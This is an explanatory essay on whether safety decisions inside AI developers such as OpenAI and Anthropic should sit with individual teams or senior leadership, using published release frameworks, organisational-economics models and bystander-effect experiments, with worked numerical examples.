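# Who decides on safety inside AI developers: individual teams or senior leadership

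## Who makes safety decisions inside an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and offers them to customers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. From the start of training to the latest update, people inside the company make many safety decisions, such as whether a training run may continue, whether a model is ready for release, and whether one tester's doubt justifies a week's delay. A decision is local when the team that builds or runs the system makes it without approval from outside the team. A decision is escalated when it is passed to people with wider authority, such as a review board, an executive or the board of directors. Every large developer uses both approaches, and the dispute is over which decisions should be local and which should be escalated.

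### From training to release

OpenAI's published procedures are a usable example because they name a person or body at most steps. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment.

The research team trains the model, and its engineers are the first people in a position to halt a run that goes wrong. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed a check above them. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*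 (2026), OpenAI wants several senior managers to review it, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI had begun to apply these guidelines and expected to revise them.

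OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a published policy last cited here in its April 2025 version, sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what safeguards they require and who approves release. After a model is trained, safety evaluators first run automated tests for signs that it has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review board whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. If the model has crossed it, a further report describes the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower conditions.

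Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision. They can do so without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Fortune (2025) reported that it has four members and is led by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor.

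The product team, which turns the model into something people use, can hold back its own launch at any point. Its discretion matters most after release, when it sends out repeated updates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to an update only if the change has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. A fine-tuned version of a model that stayed below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, and in unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. An update that changes how a chatbot talks to people but not its dangerous capabilities can therefore go out without the approval the framework would otherwise require, though other checks may still apply. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI said it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated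 model.

These arrangements keep changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* was on its way. The status of OpenAI's internal evaluators is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and the company's reply that the team remains. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside. Internal or external evaluators who cannot veto a release can stop it only by persuading someone who can.

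At Anthropic, some decisions to proceed need approval from both the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This applies when the company bases the decision partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what already exists. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request outside review of the company's risk reports, according to the policy's change log.

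### Four meanings of "decentralised"

People who call a company's safety decisions "decentralised" may be talking about who holds the relevant information, who recommends a course of action, who decides, or who answers for the result.

Economists drew similar distinctions decades ago. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into initiation (proposing it), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They treated bearing financial losses as a further role. They hypothesised that when the people who propose and carry out decisions do not bear most of the losses, the organisations that survive give ratification and monitoring to somebody else. The power to ratify is a decision right, which Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define as "the right to decide on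 and to take an action".

Four different people can hold the information about a risk, recommend what to do, make the decision and answer for the result. In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot for pharmacy customers. Ines, a tester, reads 200 trial conversations with a new version and finds four in which the chatbot tells a customer who missed a dose to take two. She reports this to Tom, who leads evaluations. Tom writes a one-page recommendation to release the new version with a warning on the screen. A vice-president reads the page and approves the release. A month later a customer falls ill, and the company dismisses the head of the pharmacy team, who never saw Tom's page.

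Suppose the company decentralises by giving the vice-president's power of approval to the head of the pharmacy team. The decision now sits with the person who takes the blame, which is probably an improvement. But Ines is still the one who saw the problem, and Tom still writes the page about it. If Tom writes "dosage wording issue, 2% of conversations", the team head will understand the problem no better than the vice-president did, even if she sits next to Ines.

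The person or group with formal authority over a decision may also have little real influence on it. If a chief executive always follows the advice of a review board, the review board decides in practice, even though its role is only advisory. A board of directors with full power to reverse releases decides very little if it never hears about the doubtful ones. Identifying who actually decides requires a record of actual decisions, because an organisation chart shows only formal authority.

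"Answering for the result" can also describe several relationships. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal entity OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. A company that pays a fine answers to a regulator, while a manager who loses a bonus answers to their employer, but neither penalty compensates the pharmacy customer.

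### Wrongful release and wrongful delay

Whoever decides can mistakenly ship something the company should have held back (a wrongful release) or hold back something that was safe to ship (a wrongful delay). Stricter checking usually reduces wrongful releases but increases wrongful delays, so a company that wants fewer of both needs better information.

Wrongful releases are easy to undercount because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Suppose that launching the pharmacy chatbot this month instead of next earns the company $10 million, but carries a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would do customers $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million. If the company expects to bear a quarter of that through lawsuits, refunds and lost business, its expected cost is $5 million, and it expects to come out $5 million ahead. Counting everyone's losses, but leaving aside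 what customers gain from having the chatbot a month early, the launch has an expected net loss of $10 million. In general, the company gains from a release when its benefit *b* exceeds *s × p × h*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *h* is its size and *s* is the share the company bears. The company and the injured together gain only if *b* exceeds *p × h*. The smaller *s* is, the more releases look worthwhile to the company despite causing a net loss overall. This can happen without anyone being callous, because the company's sales forecast includes the $10 million gain but none of its documents record the $15 million of expected harm that others bear.

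Wrongful delays can also go uncounted. The customers who would have had good advice a month earlier are also outsiders, and they do not know what they missed. A company that shelves a model never finds out for certain that it was safe, whereas newspapers sometimes report a bad release and name who was responsible. An official who fears blame more than lost sales may therefore lean towards delay. In a company racing its competitors, the pressure is more plausibly to release early, since a rival's launch sets a date to beat and makes it easier to estimate the sales lost in each week of waiting.

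### The case for local decisions

The classic argument for leaving decisions to the people closest to them comes from Hayek's (1945) case against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek wrote that the knowledge a planner needs is always scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a half-empty ship. This knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. Since circumstances also change quickly, Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

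It is easy to report an average safety test score to an executive, but the average hides which customers get the chatbot's bad advice. Ines, the tester, senses that they are the confused or frightened ones, and that impression is harder to report.

Hayek made two concessions that bear on AI companies. He allowed that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, and some safety questions, such as how hard a given pathogen is to make, are scientific. He also granted that local knowledge alone is not enough, since the man on the spot still has to fit his decision into a larger pattern he cannot see. In a market, prices help him do this. When tin grows scarce, its price rises and its users economise without knowing why. A product team has no comparable signal when its release makes trouble for another team or for the public.

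Jensen and Meckling applied the argument to decisions inside firms. They call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to pass on and "general" when it is easy, and they count it as passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. A company can give the knowledge to the person who decides, or give the right to decide to the person who has the knowledge. When the knowledge is specific, moving the decision right is often easier.

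They observe that before an accident nobody knows which fact will be crucial, so a sender who wanted to be sure of including it would have to pass on much more detail, most of it useless. Keeping a superior informed therefore takes the effort of sending all of that detail. This is relevant to nearly every inquiry after an accident, because in hindsight it often looks as if someone could have passed on the crucial fact in a single sentence. Ines may have forty oddities in her notes, and the four dosage errors stand out mainly to a reader who knows what happened later.

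But the people who receive a decision right have aims of their own, and Jensen and Meckling weigh the cost of conflicting aims against the cost of poor information. Let *d* be the number of levels a decision right sits below the chief executive's office. The cost of poor information, *I(d)*, falls as the right moves down and reaches its minimum where the relevant knowledge is. The cost of conflicting aims, *A(d)*, is zero in the chief executive's office and rises at an increasing rate as the right moves down. The best place for the right is where the sum of the two costs is smallest, which is where one more step down would lower the cost of poor information by exactly as much as it would raise the cost of conflicting aims: *−I′(d) = A′(d)*.

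At the level where the knowledge sits, *I* has stopped falling while *A* is still rising, so their sum is past its lowest point. The best place for the decision is therefore somewhat nearer the chief executive than the best-informed person is, unless that person is already at the very top. How much nearer depends on the shape of the curves, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. Jensen and Meckling also stress that specific knowledge exists at every level. A finance chief may know best how the company should borrow, and by the same reasoning an executive may know things about a regulator or a security threat that no product team does.

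Jensen and Meckling measure conflict against the chief executive's own aims, which makes *A* zero at the top and seriously limits the model's use for safety. If the chief executive's aims leave out harm to outsiders, moving a decision upward brings the company closer to those aims but doesn't make the pharmacy customer any safer.

### The case for escalation

The best argument for escalation is that one team's decision can affect other teams. In their discussion of budgets, Jensen and Meckling note that restricting a manager can make sense when a choice affects other parts of the organisation and only a higher-level performance measure can capture those effects. This is common at AI developers because several products often run on the same model. For example, if a team building a pharmacy product asks for the shared model to refuse fewer requests, the change may improve that product but weaken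 others.

Safety standards can also differ between teams. If one team's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison and another team's chatbot explains it, a poisoner will use the second. The company's protection against deliberate misuse is then only as strong as its laxest team's standard. A reviewer who covers both teams can at least notice the difference.

Deadlines also bias a team's judgment. People who have worked on a launch for nine months want it to happen, so they read ambiguous test results favorably. A reviewer with no stake in the date is freer to take the doubt seriously. Fama and Jensen separate proposing decisions from ratifying them for much the same reason. This argument supports independent review more than senior review, because a chief executive who has promised investors a product by spring has a greater stake in the deadline than the tester does.

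### What each side fears

Critics of local decisions have two main worries. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act because others could act or share the blame. If any of twelve engineers may stop a launch, each can assume that another has looked into the problem. The other worry is that standards erode. Suppose the pharmacy team's limit for faulty answers is 0.5%, and it accepts 2% once to make a holiday launch. At the next launch, 2.5% looks like a small step, and with no outsider involved, nobody brings up the original limit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process normalisation of deviance.

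Critics of escalation reply that both problems also occur at higher levels. Responsibility can spread up the hierarchy when Ines raises her concern and considers it dealt with, the review board assumes that a really worried tester would have objected more forcefully, and the vice-president points to the board's approval. Each can truthfully say that they followed the procedure. A board that has granted five exceptions will also find the sixth easier to grant, and its exceptions apply to the whole company.

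Escalating a decision also loses information. In Tom's summary, four conversations in which a chatbot recommended a double dose become "2%", and in a summary of that they might become "minor issues". A board with forty launches to review in a month reads little besides summaries, and the teams that write them soon learn which phrases get a launch approved.

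## How the number of approvers changes the errors

Even careful, honest reviewers make mistakes, and how many of those mistakes reach the public depends partly on how the company combines their verdicts. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of doing this. In a hierarchy, a project needs a yes from a lower reviewer and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, the reviewers work separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so a single yes is enough. The paper mainly compares bureaucratic economies with market economies, but it notes that the analysis also applies inside large companies.

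### One approval or two

Suppose each reviewer at an AI developer independently passes 90% of safe launches and 20% of unsafe ones. In the hierarchy, both reviewers must approve a launch, so 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe launches and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unsafe ones get through. In the polyarchy, a launch fails only if both reviewers reject it. That happens to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe launches and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of unsafe ones, so 99% of safe launches and 36% of unsafe ones get through.

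If 100 of 1,000 launches are unsafe, the hierarchy delays 171 safe launches and releases 4 unsafe ones, while the polyarchy delays 9 safe launches and releases 36 unsafe ones. The hierarchy therefore delays 162 more safe launches and releases 32 fewer unsafe ones. It is the better choice if releasing an unsafe launch does more than 162 ÷ 32, or about 5.1, times as much harm as delaying a safe one.

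Sah and Stiglitz note that the two arrangements differ only when the two reviewers disagree, in which case the polyarchy releases the launch and the hierarchy holds it back. The example has 194 such launches, 162 safe and 32 unsafe, so the choice between the arrangements depends on whether releasing the safe ones is worth releasing the unsafe ones too.

Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends heavily on how many launches are unsafe. If only 2% are, a wrongful release must be about 28 times as harmful as a wrongful delay to justify the second approval, but if 30% are, 1.3 times is enough. A company releasing small, mostly harmless updates therefore has much less reason to require two approvals than one releasing a new model whose abilities nobody has seen before.

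A veto has the same effect as a required approval, so a company where one objection is enough to stop a launch also has a hierarchy. OpenAI's proposal to give several senior managers a veto over training runs is an example. Three reviewers like the ones above would let through 73% of safe runs and 0.8% of unsafe ones. In practice, a person with a veto has to object in time, whereas a missing signature holds up the launch by itself.

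Companies can also let reviewers vote. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each extra review has a cost. With the same reviewers and the same 1,000 launches, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Approval needed | Safe launches passed | Unsafe launches passed | Wrongful delays | Wrongful releases |
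| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 90 | 20 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 171 | 4 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 9 | 36 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 25 | 10 |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers leads to fewer wrongful releases and fewer wrongful delays than relying on a single reviewer. It also does better than requiring approval from both of two reviewers, unless a wrongful release is more than about 23 times as bad as a wrongful delay. This comparison doesn't count the third reviewer's time, which may be the company's scarcest resource.

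### When the reviewers are not independent

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. That is doubtful at an AI developer, because the reviewers may well be reading the same evaluation report. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in half of all cases, the hierarchy passes 12% of unsafe launches instead of 4%, and 85.5% of safe ones.

If a wrongful delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful release as 20, one reviewer's errors add up to 90 + 400 = 490 units per 1,000 launches. With two independent reviewers, the total falls to 171 + 80 = 251. If the second reviewer repeats the first's verdict half the time, the total is about 371, so half the reduction is lost. If the second reviewer always repeats the first, the total is 490 again, and the company pays for a second review that doesn't reduce harm.

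Shared incentives are a separate problem because they can lead each reviewer to pass more unsafe launches, even if the two decide independently. Suppose both earn a bonus when the product ships by spring, and the bonus raises the share of unsafe launches each one passes from 20% to 50%. Together they would pass 25%, more than the 20% that one reviewer would pass without the bonus. Giving the second reviewer separate data would not fix this, but pay that doesn't depend on the launch date might.

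Reviewers also adjust to each other. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers in a hierarchy apply a looser standard than reviewers in a polyarchy, because the lower one knows that somebody will check again and the upper one knows that somebody already has. This makes sense in the model because it saves good projects that two strict reviewers would reject. It can also change which structure does better. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example where good and bad projects had equal stakes and reviewers chose their standards, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the projects were good.

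The looser standard makes sense only if each reviewer knows roughly how strict the other is. A vice-president might relax her standard because she believes the evaluators ran a full set of tests, when they ran only half because she would be checking. That is not the trade described in the model. Experiments are needed to show how people behave when they share a decision.

### Five teams that can each say yes

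A polyarchy gets riskier with each additional team that can release on its own. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations where any one of several people can take the same step alone. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if five product teams can each switch on the same unsafe feature, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one switches it on is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

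In this model, each team's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and nobody is selfish or biased towards acting. But the team with the highest estimate is the one that acts, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. So a company can't solve the problem just by hiring more conscientious people.

The same arithmetic applies to people who can block a step. If five reviewers each hold a veto and independently reject 10% of safe launches by mistake, only 59% of safe launches go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as mathematically the same, with the sign reversed.

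The earlier working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) discusses several remedies. The people involved can share their data and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. Each can also demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In a version where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on an estimate above 1. They can also let one person decide for everyone. Even an arbitrary choice of person, such as the tallest, removes the group's bias towards action, and in the five-team example it brings the 67% back down to 20%. Under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", the others follow the decision but remain free to disagree.

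*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, objects that acting without general consent has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. The objection is fair for scientists or dissidents facing a mistaken consensus, but it is weaker against naming one decider for a feature that five teams share, because the company loses little by doing so and a team that disagrees can still argue its case. The 67% is also an upper figure for these error rates. If all five teams rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release falls towards 20%.

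### Who decides in practice

The discussion so far has assumed that each reviewer examines the proposal. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior may know so little about a proposal that her best option is to approve whatever the team suggests, which leaves real authority with the team.

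In their model, a superior and a team each try to find out which of several projects is best. She succeeds with probability *E* and the team with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. The team's favourite is the same project with probability *α*; otherwise, in the simplest version, the team's favourite is worth nothing to her. If she knows which project is best, she picks it. If only the team knows, she approves its proposal. Her expected benefit, leaving out the cost of her effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. If she gives the decision to the team instead, her expected benefit is *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

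Let *B* be 100, *α* 0.7, *E* 0.3 and *e* 0.6. If the superior keeps the decision, she makes it herself 30% of the time, the team in effect makes it 42% of the time, and in the other 28% nobody knows enough to proceed. Her expected benefit is 59.4, compared with 54 if she delegates. But a team that can't be overruled has more reason to investigate. If *e* rises to 0.9 and she checks less, so that *E* falls to 0.2, her expected benefit from delegating is 65. This case for local decisions rests on effort and is separate from Hayek's argument about knowledge that is hard to pass on.

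Three conditions can give a team more real authority even when its superior keeps the formal right to decide. A superior with too many subordinates has less time to check each proposal. She also checks less and approves sooner when a product will soon be obsolete, because each week of checking uses up more of its useful life. Having several superiors can also weaken checking, because each benefits from the others' work and may leave it to them. A board that reviews forty launches in a month, each competing against a rival's release date, would meet all three conditions.

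Aghion and Tirole also found that a superior who holds formal authority can hear less from the team. When their aims are far apart, the team may hold back information that would help the superior investigate, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule it. When their aims are close, the team has less to fear, and keeping the decision with the superior can even encourage the team to report.

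In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the superior approves the team's proposal without being informed herself because the team's favourite project never harms her. An unsafe launch, however, can harm the person who approves it. In a footnote, they consider a case where one possible project would cause the superior a loss and the team can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to approve anything until the team produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs put a similar burden on the people who want to proceed. This requirement helps only if the reviewer can verify the evidence. A confident one-page summary is closer to what Aghion and Tirole call soft information, a suggestion the superior cannot check.

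They also describe an arrangement in which the team starts without permission and the superior can stop it later at some loss. She will step in only when the harm she discovers is greater than that loss. This is reasonable for a chatbot update that engineers can withdraw within hours, but no use for model weights that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

### Taking advice from a biased team

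A superior who lacks the team's knowledge can let the team decide and accept its bias, or keep the decision and ask for advice that the team will slant. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares these options.

Suppose a company must choose how permissive a chatbot should be, from 0 (refuses nearly everything) to 1 (answers nearly everything). The right setting is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The team knows the right setting but its superior doesn't. Her loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the right one. The team wants a setting that is higher than the right one by an amount *b*.

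If the team decides, it always overshoots by *b*, so the loss is *b*². That is 0.010 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.090 for a bias of 0.3. If the superior decides without advice, her best choice is the middle of the scale. The average squared distance from the middle of a range of length *L* is *L*²/12, so her expected loss on a scale of length 1 is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Advice is harder to work out, because the superior can't take an exact figure at face value. If she did, a team with a bias of 0.1 would say 0.4 whenever the truth was 0.3. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser in this position in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Try two ranges, "low" and "high", with the border between them at *c*:

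- On hearing "low", the superior picks the middle of the low range, *c*/2. On hearing "high", she picks (1 + *c*)/2.
- When the truth is exactly at the border, the team must be indifferent between the two words. Its preferred setting, *c* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses, at (1 + 2*c*)/4. Solving this gives *c* = 0.3.
- The truth falls in the low range 30% of the time, with an average loss of 0.3²/12 = 0.0075. It falls in the high range 70% of the time, with an average loss of 0.7²/12 = 0.0408. The overall loss is 0.3 × 0.0075 + 0.7 × 0.0408, or 0.031.

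With a bias of 0.1, the superior's loss is about three times as large when she asks for advice as when she lets the team decide. The advice can't distinguish more than two ranges, because the same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*. For a bias of 0.1 the step is 0.4, so three ranges would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. For a bias of 0.3 the step is 1.2, so not even two ranges fit and the advice is worthless. The superior then has to guess without information, and her loss is 0.083, compared with 0.090 for delegation. In this example, delegation gives the smaller loss until the bias reaches about 0.29.

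The two ranges also differ in size. A report of "low" narrows the truth to less than a third of the scale, while a report of "high" narrows it only to more than two-thirds. A superior therefore learns more when a team that wants to launch reports a problem than when it reports that all is well.

A superior could also let the team choose any setting up to a cap. With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7. When the right setting is below 0.4, the team overshoots by 0.3 as before, for a loss of 0.09. When the right setting is above 0.4, the team chooses the cap, which may be too high or too low, and the average loss is 0.03. The overall loss is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03, or 0.054.

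| Who chooses the setting | Loss at a bias of 0.1 | Loss at a bias of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team, freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Superior, with the team's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Superior, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Team, under the best cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |

A capability threshold in a safety framework works a little like this cap, since the product team has more freedom below it than above it. To set the cap well, the superior has to know how biased the team is and be able to tell when it has exceeded the cap.

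Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. This seems to count against release gates, but the result uses squared losses, which treat a miss of 0.6 as only 36 times as bad as a miss of 0.1. Some of the harms that AI developers worry about are more severe than that. If a few releases could be disastrous, a veto may still be worth having even if it doesn't improve the typical decision.

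The advantage of delegation also shrinks when the choice is yes or no. *Accept or Reject*, a later paper on such decisions, shows that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the superior has no information of her own. A team that can only advise still gets the projects it wants approved, because it recommends enough good ones along with the poor ones to make approval worthwhile. Dessein's result therefore applies more to decisions about how strict a safeguard should be or how fast to widen access than to a single go/no-go vote.

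### Sending up only the hard cases

Companies rarely choose one level for every decision. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled firms in which production workers learn to solve common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. This arrangement is often called management by exception, and it makes sense when it is hard to find out who knows the answer to a problem. It saves specialists' time and spares workers learning things they would seldom use. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that the early evidence supports many of the theory's main predictions, though the literature they survey covers topics such as wages, productivity and trade.

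When a board reviews only exceptions, safety depends on whether the team can recognise them. In the earlier example of 1,000 launches, 100 of them unsafe, if the team sends the board 60 of the unsafe launches and 90 of the safe ones and releases the rest, the board reads 150 files instead of 1,000. But 40 unsafe launches go out without review, however accurate the board is. If the board passes 20% of the unsafe launches it reviews, another 12 go out, for a total of 52. The same board would have passed 20 if it had reviewed everything. Improving the rule for what counts as an exception could therefore prevent more unsafe launches in this example than appointing better people to the board.

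A problem may also belong higher up because it affects several teams at once. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization*, studied divisions that must adapt to their own conditions while coordinating with each other, and whose managers may distort what they report. They found that a stronger need for coordination makes managers more candid with each other but less candid with headquarters. Divisions can therefore do better deciding on their own, however much coordination matters, if their managers are not too biased towards their own division.

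That works because each manager suffers when the divisions fail to fit together. Two teams that must agree on a shared model's interface are in the same position. But a team whose chatbot answers questions about poisons that other teams' chatbots refuse may not suffer from the mismatch, and may even gain users, so it has no reason of its own to adopt their policy.

### Whether the superior is less biased than the team

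Dessein's model, like Jensen and Meckling's, measures bias against the superior's own aims. We can instead measure it from the setting that is best for everyone, including outsiders. If the team wants a setting that is too permissive by *t* and the superior wants one that is too permissive by *s*, the public's loss is *t*² when the team decides. When the superior decides, the loss is *s*² plus whatever is lost because the team's advice is imperfect, which depends on the gap between *t* and *s*.

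Suppose the team's bias is 0.1, but the chief executive has promised investors a spring launch and has a bias of 0.2. If the team decides, the public's loss is 0.010. If the team escalates the decision to the executive, the loss is 0.071, of which 0.040 comes from the executive's bias and 0.031 from the slanted advice.

If a team and its managers both have a bias of 0.3, they trust each other completely and the advice is perfect, but the public still loses 0.090 whoever decides. Good communication between them is therefore weak evidence that their decisions are safe, since people who share a bias have no reason to mislead each other.

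These models don't show whether *s* is usually larger or smaller than *t*. That depends on who owns shares, who has promised a date, and who will have to face a regulator, and it can change when a new person takes over. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised, because one very good or very bad person at the top affects many appointments. A company that concentrates its release decisions in one office takes a similar risk, because the quality of those decisions depends heavily on who holds that office.

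A reviewer whose bias lies between the team's and the public's can somewhat reduce the public's loss. Suppose the team has a bias of 0.3. If the team decides, the public loses 0.090. If a reviewer with no bias decides, she gets no usable advice from the team, and the public loses 0.083. A reviewer with a bias of 0.15 is close enough to the team for it to give her two-range advice, and the public's loss falls to 0.066. Dessein likewise found cases in which a superior does best by handing control to an intermediary, and Aghion and Tirole suggested a manager whose aims lie between the superior's and the team's. The advantage disappears if the reviewer can run her own tests, because she then doesn't depend on the team's account and can be as strict as the public would want.

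## Experiments on shared and delegated responsibility

People often care less about a harm when somebody else could also prevent it. The models above leave out this effect, although their reviewers can be mistaken, biased or badly informed. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s and economists more recently, mostly with students as participants.

### One witness or five

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 New York University students for what they said was an intercom discussion about college life. Each student sat alone in a room. The other voices were recordings, and one recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures. Later he seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what other listeners were doing.

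Among students who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. The average response times for the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said they had known that other people were listening but that this hadn't affected what they did. Staff interviewed after a bad launch are likely to give similar answers, which may be wrong even if they are sincere.

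The victim needs only one listener to act. If listeners act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports the seizure before it ends is about 85%, whether there are one, two or five. Each person is less likely to act in a larger group, and this almost exactly offsets the larger number of people. But help comes later in larger groups. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds in, the chance that the victim had been helped was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. If engineers behave like these students, a launch is no more likely to be stopped when five of them have the power to stop it than when one does, and the stop would probably come later.

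The effect has held up in later experiments, though its size depends on the situation. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The bystander-effect*, pooled decades of studies and found that it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6% did if another person was with them. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. People seem to respond to an obvious danger whether or not others are present. Ines's four odd answers about missed doses are a less obvious danger, closer to the case of the skinny man.

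For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded 219 surveillance videos of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and the odds of help rose by a factor of about 1.1 with each additional bystander. The average video had 16 bystanders, of whom nearly four intervened, so most individuals did not intervene. As PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* noted, the definition of intervening was broad enough to include a calming touch. Bystanders were not randomly assigned to fights, so the higher odds of help in larger crowds may partly reflect differences between the fights.

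It isn't clear whether people are more likely to help when they can see each other. A bystander on a street can see that nobody has stepped in yet, but can also take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older studies, described in *Bystander Effect*, found that larger groups made help more likely, at least when the bystanders could not all see each other. If a shared bug tracker shows that twelve colleagues read a report and moved on, a thirteenth could therefore mistakenly conclude that nothing is wrong.

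### When one person is enough to cause the harm

In an emergency, one helper may be enough to prevent harm, but when any one of several teams can release an unsafe feature, one team is enough to cause harm, even if the others hold back. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied the second situation in an experiment with real consequences.

The 252 participants in Bonn, mainly undergraduates, chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. They first watched a video of mice being gassed. The laboratory mice were surplus to research and would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money got €10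 whatever the others did, but if one or more people in a group chose it, all eight mice died.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and every group lost all its mice.

Falk and colleagues explain the difference by whether people are pivotal, meaning that their own choice changes the outcome. Someone deciding alone is always pivotal, but a group member is pivotal only if the other seven all choose to save the mice. Suppose a participant values €10 at 1, counts the deaths as a moral loss of *c*, and estimates the chance of being pivotal at *p*. Taking the money gives 1 − *c*. Refusing it gives −(1 − *p*)*c*, because the mice may die anyway. Taking the money is therefore at least as good whenever *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

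A student for whom the deaths are as bad as losing €40, so that *c* is 4, would refuse the money if she were deciding alone. In a group, with the same values, she would take it if she thought her chance of being pivotal was 25% or less.

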